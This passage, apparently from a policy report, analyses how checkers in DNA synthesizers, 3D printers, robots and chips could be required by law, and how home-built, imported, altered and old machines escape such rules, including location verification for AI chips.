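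Biosecurity rules use two kinds of screening. Customer screening checks who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the product. Sequence screening compares the requested DNA with sequences of concern, which are stretches linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A manufacturer can screen the customer once, when it sells the machine, but sequence screening has to happen on every run because the manufacturer cannot know at the time of sale what the laboratory will make.

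#### The 2024 framework and its replacement

The White House issued the first federal framework in April 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, describes it as a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. Recipients could buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers only from companies that followed the framework.

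The framework also covered the machines' use after sale. Manufacturers were supposed to build in sequence screening as a required step before synthesis, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The center's compliance guide (2024) adds that they should track legitimate use of their machines, including transfers to new users, and sell the machines' special chemicals only to legitimate customers, even if they had never screened the machine's buyer. Controlling the chemicals is a clever way to restrict the use of older machines, as long as no other company sells a substitute.

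In May 2025 an executive order required agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They took much longer, and the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* said the order had left the framework's status uncertain. The White House issued the replacement, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027.

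NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy DNA and synthesizers from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A synthesizer must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for machines that work offline. NIST, the US standards agency, writes the standards, maintains the list of sequences of concern, and tests screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks. Violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.

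These arrangements are stricter than those in the printer laws. NIST examines the screeners instead of relying on the companies' own statements, and a university has a lot to lose if one of its researchers breaks the rules. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, says Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

But the policy doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in the same report that it covers only new synthesizers. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines. Endy doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work, and NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Unlike an ordinary approved product, a synthesizer that waits for a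 screener depends on that funding, because somebody has to maintain the list for as long as the machine is in use.

#### Proposed laws in the United States and Europe

Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. The main Senate bill, from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, is S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). As introduced, it would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to write binding rules requiring everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis equipment in the United States, including resellers, to screen both sequences and customers. Auditors would check their work and send test orders at random intervals. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages, and an individual up to $500,000.

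However, the bill never explicitly requires the synthesizer to check each run. It requires providers to "implement screening protocols" for sequences of concern, and its statement of purpose refers to screening orders and customers. That is clear enough for a company that sells DNA, but an order for a synthesizer contains no sequence to screen. The Secretary could interpret the duty as covering every later run, though a manufacturer might argue that Congress meant it to cover only the sale. NSTM-6 avoids this ambiguity by stating what the machine must refuse.

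NTI wants Congress to combine the bill with a similar one in the House, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. Srimokla and Petrie, whose synthesizer design appears below, count it among the measures that are starting to make screening mandatory. Until such a law applies, the Machinery Regulation mainly protects people near the synthesizer. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom and New Zealand. She suggests that American rules on market access could spread screening to other countries without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. The Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* makes a similar prediction about printers,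 since manufacturers may not want to make a separate model for New York and California.

### From the sale to every run

The printer laws require a check on every job, but they place the legal duty on the seller. An owner who switches off the blocking technology at home does not violate either sales ban, though making a gun may still be illegal. Both bans also cover second-hand sales. Under California's final text, someone who sells an old printer after the ban begins could break the law even if they bought it years earlier. The June draft exempted such sales, and the department may restore the exemption.

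A synthesizer's buyer may be entirely legitimate while a later user is not, so customer screening at the sale becomes less reliable as the machine gets older. Srimokla and Petrie (2026), in *Towards Hardware-Governed Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, propose a machine that asks permission for every run. It would contain a guarantee processor, a separate computer modelled on the one that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed for AI chips. A run would start as follows:

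1. An outside service or the guarantee processor screens the requested sequence. The result is a signed statement containing a hash, a short code calculated from the sequence, which identifies the sequence without revealing it.
2. The guarantee processor sends the statement to a regulator, along with the machine's identity and a fresh random number that prevents anyone from reusing an old approval.
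3. The regulator checks the statement and signs the request. It may first ask for proof of the operator's identity or check the machine's location.
4. The guarantee processor verifies the signature and calculates the hash again from the sequence that the machine is about to make. If the hashes don't match, the run stops.

Without the last step, an operator could get permission for one sequence and make another. Sensors would also monitor the synthesis to confirm that the machine makes the DNA the regulator approved. A laboratory without a constant internet connection could store a few approvals in advance, each valid for one sequence and with a strict expiry date. Srimokla and Petrie aim to stop skilled hobbyists and small teams, and say that the design would not withstand a well-resourced state.

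The hashes answer the privacy objection well, at least for DNA. They would be harder to use for printers, because a DNA sequence is a string of letters that a computer can compare piece by piece, while many different files can describe the same shape.

The guarantee processor does much the same job as a proof checker, but it checks for a regulator's signature instead of a proof. The signature shows that a regulator approved the run, but it doesn't prove that the DNA is harmless. Signing also requires a secret key, which a proof doesn't need, and anyone who steals that key can approve any run. Srimokla and Petrie would reduce this risk by requiring several regulators to sign.

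### Lists and proofs

A list-based screener estimates whether a job is harmful by measuring how closely the job resembles known harmful items, so a dangerous item that resembles nothing on the list may pass. Examiners can measure the screener's error rate only by testing it on samples, and that rate will change as people create new designs.

A proof establishes a stated property P(x) of the job being checked. If the checker works, it produces no false positives or negatives with respect to P, although the machine will refuse a harmless job if nobody can find its proof. The remaining error is the difference between P and H, which depends on whoever wrote the specification.

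Screening targets reflect this. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening orders and customers by 2030, and 90% correctly identifying sequences of concern in realistic tests. Those goals are sensible for a classifier, but a proof checker that accepted one in ten false proofs would be unacceptable.

Monrad and colleagues also want policies to leave a bad actor uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. New York has similar reasons for restricting access to its planned library of gun files. Proof-carrying code requires disclosure, because whoever writes a proof has to know the rule. If the rule is a secret list, the machine's AI cannot prove that a job complies with it. The regulator would have to either publish the list or let a trusted service check the job against it and send the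 machine a signed answer instead of a proof.

#### Could "not a gun part" be a specification?

The simplest check is that the file x is not identical to any file on a list L (x ∉ L). Like an exact list of DNA sequences, this check misses anything left off the list.

A broader version requires the shape to differ from every listed part by more than a set amount:

d(x, g) > δ for every g in L

Here d measures the difference between two shapes, and δ is the smallest difference allowed. Software could prove that a design meets this specification, but the regulator has to choose δ. If δ is large, the printer blocks many harmless tubes and brackets, and if it is small, the printer allows gun parts that differ noticeably from the listed ones. A classifier involves the same trade-off, but here the regulator makes it openly when writing the rule.

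A third option is to formalise the legal definition. California defines a firearm partly as a device "designed to be used as a weapon", and a design file doesn't record what its author intended. Parts are even harder. Whether a part belongs to a gun depends on the other parts somebody combines it with, so a strict rule would require that

for every set of other parts Y, x and Y together do not make a firearm

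Many ordinary screws and springs fail this test because some gun uses them. A printer that enforced it would refuse a large share of everyday jobs. New York's law includes "a major component of a firearm" among the forbidden parts, and a checker cannot interpret that phrase sensibly the way a person can.

#### Could "not a pathogen" be one?

Since nobody can prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, NSTM-6 replaces the question with a procedure. NIST maintains the list and the algorithm, and a sequence is acceptable if a verified screener authorizes it. If S is the current version of the screener, the rule for the synthesizer is

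make x only if S(x) = pass

An engineer could prove that the machine's software always obeys this rule, assuming that the hardware works. The printer laws have the same structure, because they require an algorithm to evaluate and approve the file before printing. For both machines, a proof could therefore rule out a bypass in the software, but it would not change the screener's error rate.

A regulator could get more from proof by listing the designs a machine may make instead of those it may not. The rule that every job must match an approved design is exact, and nothing harmful gets through unless somebody approved it by mistake. A factory that prints the same 200 brackets every month could work this way. But a research laboratory buys a synthesizer largely to make sequences that nobody has made before, so it would need a new approval for almost every run.

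## How would self-built, imported and altered machines escape?

Approval applies only when a company sells a machine, when somebody imports it and, under some laws, when its owner first puts it into service. A machine could run without a checker because its owner built it at home, imported it without inspection, altered it after the sale, or bought it before the requirement began. Some rules also exempt whole classes of product, as the FCC's do for factory controllers.

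Old machines would be the largest gap for many years. There would probably be far fewer home-built and altered machines, but they matter more for deliberate attacks because an attacker needs only one.

### Machines people build for themselves

*Home-built devices*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, exempts a device from FCC authorization if its builder does not market it, does not assemble it from a kit, and makes no more than five for personal use. Since an individual may not have the instruments to test the device, the builder only has to follow good engineering practice and meet the technical standards as far as practicable.

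Exempting five self-built devices is reasonable for radio interference, because five imperfect devices can disturb only their surroundings. If a law requiring checkers in DNA synthesizers copied this exception, one person could build five synthesizers without checkers. The ban on kits would at least stop a company from avoiding the rule by selling synthesizers unassembled.

The FCC's rules don't define "personal use". In July 2026 the FCC proposed defining it in its import rules as noncommercial use by an individual or a not-for-profit entity, and asked whether to apply the same definition to home-built devices. A drug company could not claim the exception under that definition, but a university laboratory might be able to.

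The EU's Radio Equipment Directive has looser rules for kits. It exempts kits that radio amateurs assemble and use themselves, and equipment that they build or modify. Amateurs need a licence to transmit, so the state has some control over the person even though nobody examines the equipment.

American law has a similar exemption for transmitters that work only on amateur frequencies, and some retailers have applied it too broadly. The FCC cited the hobby shop HobbyKing for selling transmitters as amateur equipment although they could apparently also operate on other frequencies. The FCC has now proposed requiring a warning at the point of sale and asked whether shops should check each buyer's licence.

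A home-built car gets no such exemption, because it needs registration before it can use public roads, and registration requires approval. EU law therefore allows individual approval, in which an authority examines one particular vehicle instead of a type. A country may waive some of the usual requirements if it imposes suitable alternatives. It could require an amateur builder to buy an approved checker as a separate part, and the examiner would confirm that the car obeys it. This would cost more per vehicle than type approval, and it would not cover a car that never leaves private land.

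American drone law exempts people who build their own drones from its manufacturing requirements, but whoever flies the drone must still follow the operating rules. *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a rule from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location in flight. Factory-made drones must also have a built-in check that grounds them if the broadcast fails, according to *Remote ID Rules for Home-Built FPV Drones*, a guide from the drone school Pilot Institute.

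*Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, exempts home-built drones from its rules on design and production. It defines these as drones that an individual built "solely for education or recreation". It also exempts drones of 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less and those made exclusively for aeronautical research. The pilot of a home-built drone must still follow the operating rules, usually by attaching a separate broadcast module or flying at a site the FAA has recognised for drones without one.

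This exemption covers only machines built for education or recreation, so a drone built for an attack does not qualify. But the authorities can't tell what a drone is for while someone is building it, so the limit mainly makes it easier to prosecute the builder afterwards.

### Direct imports

The FCC lets an individual import up to three unauthorized devices for personal use if they belong to one of four categories. One category covers computers and other equipment that emits radio energy only as a by-product. A company may import up to 4,000 unauthorized units of a model for testing and product development, and up to 12,000 for certain activities before sales begin. Further exceptions cover trade shows and repairs.

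The same allowances apply to ordinary equipment and to equipment on the Covered List, the FCC's list of national security threats. The FCC has proposed cutting the testing allowance for listed equipment to 40 units, which in its experience seems to be enough, and has asked whether to abolish the personal allowance for that equipment. A checker law would need limits at least this strict, and should have no personal allowance for DNA synthesizers.

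Illegal imports are a bigger problem because customs officers check so few of the goods. According to *EU customs*, an account of a European Commission report in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, nearly six billion items entered free circulation in the EU in 2025. Officers checked 387,588 of them, or about one in 15,000. They suspended the entry of 205,888 and finally refused 58,391.

They checked 203 items per million in 2022 and 65 per million in 2025. The number of checks rose over that period, from roughly 300,000, but imports quadrupled.

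Many of the unchecked goods break EU rules. The European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action* (2026) reports that more than half of 20,000 toys and small electronic goods failed to meet EU standards. Laboratories tested a selection of them and found 84% of those dangerous. The inspections were targeted, so the average parcel is probably more likely to comply. But if only 1% of the 5.9 billion low-value items that entered in 2025 broke the rules, that would still be 59 million items, about a thousand for every item that customs refused.

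Officers' detection rates also differ greatly between countries. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *By 2025, 97 per cent of parcels in the European Union*, the best-performing member states identified non-compliant products at 384 times the rate of the worst, down from 1,884 times in 2024. Goods that enter through the weakest country can still move freely to the others.

Some of the failures in these inspections were missing labels and safety documents, which an officer can notice. But a robot without a working checker might look exactly like an approved one, and an officer with a few minutes for each parcel could not tell them apart.

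#### Fewer parcels and a responsible importer

Since July 2026 the EU has charged a customs duty of €3 per item on consignments worth up to €150, which used to enter duty-free. French customs figures reported by Euronews (2026) show that the number of small parcels entering the EU fell by 30 to 40%. By mid-September it had halved, according to Euronews' *EU halves cheap parcel influx in bid to rein in Chinese e-commerce* (2026). If total imports halved and officers made as many checks as before, they would still check only about one item in 7,700.

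The other reforms may help more. The European Commission's *Guidance and legal text on temporary flat fee on low-value imports* (2026) explains that importers have had to declare product identifiers since 1 November, to help customs find unsafe goods. If approved machines had these identifiers, customs could check them against a list of approved models before a parcel arrived. This would fail if the importer declared a false identifier, and it would not show whether the checker in that particular machine worked.

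In September the European Parliament also approved a reform that treats online platforms as importers, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter customs rules with new fees and oversight* (2026). Platforms will have to ensure that the goods comply with EU law. They must also be established in the EU or have a representative there, which would give authorities someone they could fine.

In 2024 the FCC proposed a penalty of $730,000, the legal maximum, against Eken, a foreign maker of doorbell cameras, for false statements about its US agent. In July 2026 it proposed fines against eight companies that had allegedly ignored letters asking whether they were trying to market restricted devices. Law360's *FCC Floats $200K In Fines Over 'Covered List' Probes* puts the total at about $200,000, which is small for a company with large US sales.

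The large number of parcels is mainly a problem for checking cheap drones and control boards. A DNA synthesizer costs far more than €150, so it would normally arrive with a full customs declaration. Customs could also refer every synthesizer to a specialist, because there are few of them.

### Alteration after the sale

An owner could disable an approved checker by replacing the machine's firmware or control board, or by interfering with the sensors the checker relies on. Replacing the board raises the hardest legal problem, because so little of the approved design may remain that the result is effectively a self-built machine in a factory-made body.

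Existing laws punish only some of these alterations. US manuals warn owners that unapproved changes could "void the user's authority to operate the equipment", wording that appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Home-built devices* (2013). But removing a checker would probably not break the FCC's rules unless the removal affected the radio. The EU's Machinery Regulation would require a company, but not a private owner, to reassess the altered machine. Lawmakers have hesitated to punish owners, and California dropped its proposal to make disabling a 3D printer's blocking technology an offence.

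Companies that supply the means to alter machines are easier to act against. The FCC has proposed banning advertisements that promote modifying an authorized device to operate outside its approved limits. Its example is software-defined radios, which researchers use legitimately but a skilled person can alter to operate illegally. The FCC is unsure whether it has the authority to impose this ban and whether the ban would be compatible with freedom of speech. A similar rule for checkers would have to let security researchers publish weaknesses so that manufacturers repair them.

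A regulator could also require approval for replacement control boards. The Covered List already includes flight controllers for drones, but the FCC interprets this to cover only those "designed and intended primarily" for drones. A general-purpose camera that someone could attach to a drone does not count as a drone component. Under the same distinction, a regulator could require a checker in every spare board made for a particular robot, but not in a hobby computer that an owner could program to replace the board.

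Tachographs give some idea of how common alteration might be. The European Commission assumed that 2% of vehicles broke the tachograph rules. Alteration could be more common in laboratories and factories, which have no roadside checks, or less common if the checker rarely interrupted normal work.

### Machines already in use

New product rules usually don't apply to existing machines. Examples are the FCC's July listing of foreign-made mobile robots (FCC, 2026) and the EU's Machinery Regulation.

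Governments have good reasons to exempt machines already in use, because owners bought them in good faith, many old ones have no processor that could run a checker, and a sudden ban could close factories and hospitals. But the exemption can last as long as the machine does and can pass to a second-hand buyer. eBay told the FCC that used and refurbished goods make up 40% of its sales.

An exemption for a model can last even longer than one for a machine. The FCC notes that its certifications remain valid indefinitely unless withdrawn, revoked or ended by a later rule. A manufacturer could therefore keep building new robots without a checker if it had certified the model before the checker rule. The FCC has asked whether authorizations should expire after ten years. It has also asked whether expiry should stop only further sales, which would leave old machines in use, or also bar the use of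 devices already sold.

### How much of the fleet would be covered?

Consider a fleet of constant size in which every machine lasts L years. Owners replace 1/L of the fleet each year. If a share s of new machines complies, the share of the whole fleet with a checker after t years is

c(t) = s·t/L, for t up to L

With s = 0.9 and L = 15, coverage is 30% after five years. It reaches 90% after fifteen years and then stops rising.

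How soon the rule takes full effect depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. The FCC mentions consumer equipment with an expected life of less than five years, for which the rule would take full effect quickly. Cars last much longer. If ages are evenly distributed from new to L, the average age is L/2, so a country whose average car is 12 years old has an L of about 24. The table adds a factory that replaces its controllers every 20 years. The figures for cars and controllers are assumptions, but an authority could replace them with registration data or a factory survey.

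| Equipment | L in years | Covered after 5 years | Covered after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived consumer device | 5 | 90% | 90% |
| Illustrative machine | 15 | 30% | 60% |
| Industrial controller | 20 | 23% | 45% |
| Car | 24 | 19% | 38% |

Owners' reactions would slow the growth in coverage. If they bought two years' worth of machines just before the deadline to avoid the checker, and few afterwards, coverage of the illustrative fleet after five years would be about 18% instead of 30%. If they also kept old machines running for 20 years instead of 15, coverage would be about 14%.

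Growth works in the other direction. If sales grow at a continuous rate g, recent machines make up more of the fleet, and the formula becomes

c(t) = s · (1 − e^(−gt)) / (1 − e^(−gL))

If the fleet grows at g = 0.2, or about 22% a year, and s and L stay the same, coverage after five years is 60%, twice the figure for a constant fleet. This is a strong argument for introducing the requirement early in products such as mobile robots, while most of the machines people will eventually own have yet to be built.

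Old machines are the largest gap in the estimate. With the constant fleet and a 15-year life, if owners disable 2% of the checkers (the rate assumed for tachographs), 70.6% of the machines have no working checker after five years. Old machines account for 66.7 percentage points of that, new machines that never complied (including illegal imports and home-built ones) for 3.3, and altered machines for 0.6. A regulator who wanted broad coverage quickly would therefore gain much more from upgrading old machines than from pursuing people who tamper with new ones.

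### Accidents and attackers

Fleet coverage is a useful measure of how well the rule prevents accidents. If robots are similar and do similar jobs, fitting checkers to 60% of them prevents roughly 60% of the injuries that checkers on all of them would prevent. Robots that escape the rule therefore reduce its benefit only in proportion to their number.

Self-building should have little effect on that kind of safety. A car factory would gain little by building its own robots, because it needs hundreds that run all day, with spare parts and support from a supplier. The FCC's limit of five devices for personal use would exclude it anyway. Hobbyists have more freedom, but they make few machines, and those are usually less powerful.

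An attacker doesn't need a large number of machines or years of reliable service. Suppose an attacker can get access to k machines chosen at random from a fleet with coverage c. The probability that at least one lacks a checker is

1 − cᵏ

With c = 0.9 and k = 10, this is 65%. Even at 99% coverage, it is almost 10%. A real attacker would look for an old machine rather than choose at random.

Building a machine that makes long, accurate DNA takes much more skill than assembling a drone from hobby-shop parts, so a checker requirement would obstruct an amateur biologist more than an amateur drone pilot. The skill barrier may fall as AI models get better at guiding people through unfamiliar technical work, and that prospect is one of the reasons for wanting checkers.

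A group that can build its own synthesizer would escape a rule on finished equipment. The rule could still stop people with less skill and force others to spend time and buy unusual parts, which would give the police more chances to notice them. Tegmark and Omohundro want protection against AI far more capable than people, and a rule with these gaps cannot provide that alone.

### Remedies after the sale

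All four gaps exist because the duty falls on the seller, the importer or the first user. A legislature could also forbid anyone to operate a listed machine without a working checker, regardless of who built it, where it came from or when it was made. The American radio statute already forbids people to "use" devices that violate the FCC's rules, and the FCC notes that even someone who borrows an unauthorized device could be liable.

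An operating duty is hard to enforce, which is why Congress gave the FCC power over sales in 1968. Such a duty would need at least some of the following support.

**Registration** would show the authorities where the machines are. The FCC has proposed a public register of all devices approved by self-declaration, partly because it no longer trusts that companies always test them properly. In the past year it has removed 28 entities from its authorization system for misconduct or security risks. An operating duty would need a register of individual machines and their owners, but the FCC's would list models.

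Such a list would be manageable for DNA synthesizers but very burdensome for 3D printers. The FCC estimates that verifying one buyer's amateur radio licence would take a shop up to an hour. At an hour per machine, registering 10,000 sales a year would take about six full-time clerks, and registering ten million would take about 6,000. Owners would also lose some privacy, and criminals could use a stolen register to find the machines.

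**Operating permits** go further, because the owner has to show that the checker works before using the machine. They would also cover home-built machines, as vehicle registration covers home-built cars. If permits expired after ten years and every machine needed a checker for renewal, old equipment would be covered too, and the car fleet in the table would reach its maximum coverage in less than 24 years.

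Europe has done something similar by requiring even old lorries in international haulage to have the newest tachograph. Haulage companies could replace one standard device, whereas a robot maker might have to redesign the control system of each old model. Many old machines would be cheaper to replace than to upgrade, so lawmakers should expect demands for compensation.

They would also need evidence that owners had removed the old equipment. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* describes a broadband provider that paid $11,000 to settle an FCC investigation after it could not confirm it had properly destroyed foreign equipment under a federal security programme.

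**Compulsory insurance** would give private companies a reason to inspect. An insurer could refuse to cover a robot without a checker, or charge more to insure one, and could send its own engineer to inspect the machine. This would work best for ordinary accidents, where insurers have enough claims to estimate the risk. No insurer could cover the losses from a pandemic, and terrorists would not buy insurance. Honest owners, including small laboratories that have never had an accident, would pay the premiums.

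**Site inspections** are the only one of these measures that could reliably find a replaced control board. If one inspector can examine 100 machines a year, allowing for travel, tests and reports, a country with 2,000 DNA synthesizers would need 20 inspectors to examine each one annually. Examining a million industrial robots annually would take 10,000 inspectors, so for robots the authority would have to rely on random checks and large fines. Inspectors would also need legal power to enter private premises, and normally a warrant to enter a home.

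None of these measures will find a machine whose owner never registers it. Controlling the special chemicals that synthesizers use, an idea from the 2024 federal framework, would help because even a home-built synthesizer needs them. This approach wouldn't work for home-built drones, which need only a charged battery.

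## Would enforcement in the chip do better?

If every microcontroller contained a checker, so would home-built synthesizers and any board bought to replace an approved one. The main attraction of chip-level enforcement is that it would cover these machines, which are hard to reach with a condition of sale. However, the same chip can control a toy or a centrifuge, and a rule for all microcontrollers would burden billions of harmless products. The proposals closest to becoming law in late 2026 avoid these problems because they cover only a few expensive AI chips and mostly track where those chips are.

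### What a chip can enforce

Secure boot lets a chip control which software it runs. The manufacturer puts a small start-up program in memory that nobody can rewrite, along with a key for checking signatures. When the chip powers on, this program checks the signature on the next program before starting it, and that program checks the one after. Bill Foster, a US congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, wanted to use a similar lock for export controls. His 2025 plan would have stopped unlicensed AI chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

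A chip can also prove its identity. The factory gives it a secret key that never leaves the chip, and anyone who wants to identify the chip sends it a random number to sign. The chip can use the same key to sign a fingerprint of its software for remote attestation.

Finally, a chip can keep the checker and its keys away from other software. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate part of the main chip that stores keys and performs cryptography. They would add sensors that detect tampering and trigger the deletion of the keys. A robot whose motor drive obeyed only signed commands would stop working once the keys were gone. They acknowledge that an attacker could trigger the deletion to disable a machine. Disabling a hospital's infusion pump this way could be as dangerous as running it without a checker.

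None of these functions shows what the chip's outputs do. Suppose a chip switches the current in a motor's coils through f cycles per second. In a common type of motor, the shaft turns at

60f / p revolutions per minute

where p is the number of pairs of magnetic poles. With f = 1,000 and seven pairs, typical of a hobby drone, the motor turns at about 8,600 revolutions per minute. With one pair it turns at 60,000, roughly the speed of a centrifuge for enriching uranium. The chip sends the same signal in both cases. Someone could store the value of p in the chip, but the chip could not easily confirm it, and p doesn't reveal whether the shaft turns a propeller or a centrifuge.

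Chip-level rules suit AI chips better because regulators mostly want to control the computation itself. But the context of that computation still matters. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training AI for an intermediary with ties to China.

### Location checks for AI chips

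The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 to combat the smuggling of AI chips to China. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the bill applies to high-performance AI chips in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism has to help show whether someone has diverted the chip to a forbidden destination, but it need not be in the chip, because periodic audits of the customer's site also count. Rehman objects that a company could move the evidence before a scheduled visit, so inspections should be random or at very short notice.

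The Chip Security Act is close to passing. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his approval was the last one needed to attach the act and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text.

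The most demanding option in the bill is a ping. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals cross optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most

200 × t/2 = 100t km

away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass for one near a server in Frankfurt. But if the smuggler copies the secret key to a computer in Frankfurt, that computer can reply instead.

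The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In the formula, 20 miles corresponds to about a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is enough to tell Germany from China, but not always Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait.

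In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately but never in writing that it could do what the bill requires, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Other evidence also suggests that tracking is feasible. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a working prototype on Nvidia's H100 chip that a small team of software engineers built in a few weeks. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy research institute IAPS, finds that a software-only version looks feasible and fairly cheap.

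On 30 November Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for proving a chip's identity and location. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The claim that tracking is infeasible now looks weak, although Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

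It is less clear whether tracking is worth the cost. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September, expects location checks to produce useful leads at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but warns that they have significant shortcomings. It recommends backing up pings with physical inspections and having an independent company run the servers. The agency responsible for following up the leads also has extremely constrained resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

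A location check doesn't stop the chip from doing anything, so it resembles a tachograph more than a proof checker. The second processor that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose for AI chips could block a chip that broke a rule, but their design is also meant only for the most capable AI.

#### Why these proposals leave out cheap controllers

If checking a chip's location cost $10 a year, the annual cost would be about 0.03% of the price of a $30,000 AI chip but ten times the price of a $1 microcontroller. An AI chip also usually sits in a data centre with a permanent network connection, while the microcontroller in a pump may never connect to a network.

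The United States also has more influence over AI chips than over microcontrollers. A few companies design most of the best AI chips, and the US government can attach its conditions to export licences. Microcontrollers come from many firms in many countries, including China. The Chip Security Act is therefore weak evidence that a government could put a checker in every microcontroller.

### Comparing the two routes

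The table compares a checker in every control chip with a checker in selected dangerous machines.

| Test | Every control chip | Selected machines |
|---|---|---|
| Firms and designs to supervise | Fewer, but many are abroad | More, but the list can be short |
| Units covered | Billions a year | Only the listed machines |
| Information about the machine's use | Only what somebody enters | The whole machine, with its sensors and motors |
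| Resistance to alteration | Better, because new spare chips have a checker too | Worse, because an owner can replace the control board |
| Delay | New chips, then new machines | New machines |
| Effect on harmless products | Large | Small |
| Reach across borders | Follows the chip abroad, if its maker complies | Covers imports, whoever made the chip |

**Supervision.** *FCC Certification Market 2025*, an analysis of FCC data by the testing company IB-Lenhardt, counts 43,131 certifications by 18 certification bodies in 2025, or about 2,400 per body. Fewer models were certified, because a device with several functions can have several grants under one FCC ID, as In Compliance Magazine points out. The count excludes products that need only self-declaration.

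Most certified products would not need a checker. If 1% needed one, and each examination took an engineer three months, the work would occupy about 108 engineers. An authority supervising chips might have only 50 security designs to examine, each used in many products, but it would still not know whether the machines built around those chips had a bypass.

Enforcement in the chip would also make harmless products more expensive. Suppose a checker adds ten cents to the price of a microcontroller, and one microcontroller in 1,000 ends up in a dangerous machine. Buyers would then pay a total of $100 for every dangerous machine that gets a checker. Under a rule for finished equipment, the same $100 could buy a better checker for that machine, and the other 999 products would not need one.

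Hobbyists and students would have a worse problem, because they write their own software. If a chip accepted software signed with its owner's key, an attacker could sign software too. If it required an official signature, a student would need permission to make a light blink. The chip could instead require a proof that the software has some safety property, but hardly any useful safety property applies to both a light and a centrifuge.

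Chip-level enforcement is clearly better against an owner who alters a robot by replacing its control board, because any new board would also have a checker. But the owner could use an old chip from a washing machine, buy one from a country without the rule, or keep the compliant chip and wire the motor to something else.

Enforcement in the chip would take longer to start, because chipmakers would have to design new chips and machine makers would have to redesign their boards around them. A rule on finished machines could use chips already on the market. If the redesign took three years, machines lasted 15 years, and 90% of new machines complied with either rule, the chip rule would cover 12% of machines after five years, compared with 30% for the rule on finished machines. After ten years, the figures would be 42% and 60%. The chip rule might eventually reach more machines, including home-built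 ones. If it reached 98% of new machines, it would overtake the other rule after about 17 years.

Chip-level enforcement can cover AI chips much faster. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that software could in principle add location checks to Nvidia GPUs that have already left the United States.

The Chip Security Act applies to American-controlled chips in foreign countries, but not to the same chips inside the United States. A condition of sale, by contrast, covers machines sold at home, including foreign ones, but not machines sold and used abroad.

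A chip rule could in theory do both, but foreign customers would have to accept chips that another government can monitor or switch off. CSIS asks whether the Act would preserve global trust in American technology. That concern is more serious for microcontrollers than for leading AI chips, because microcontroller customers have more alternatives.

### Why each route needs the other

Even a rule on finished equipment depends on chips, because a checker is reliable only if its root of trust is sound. Suppose an examiner confirms a proof that a checker's code is correct, but a flaw in the chip's start-up program lets an attacker load different code. The proof then doesn't apply to the code that is running. If the chip reports its software to the authority, the attacker's code might even send the original checker's fingerprint.

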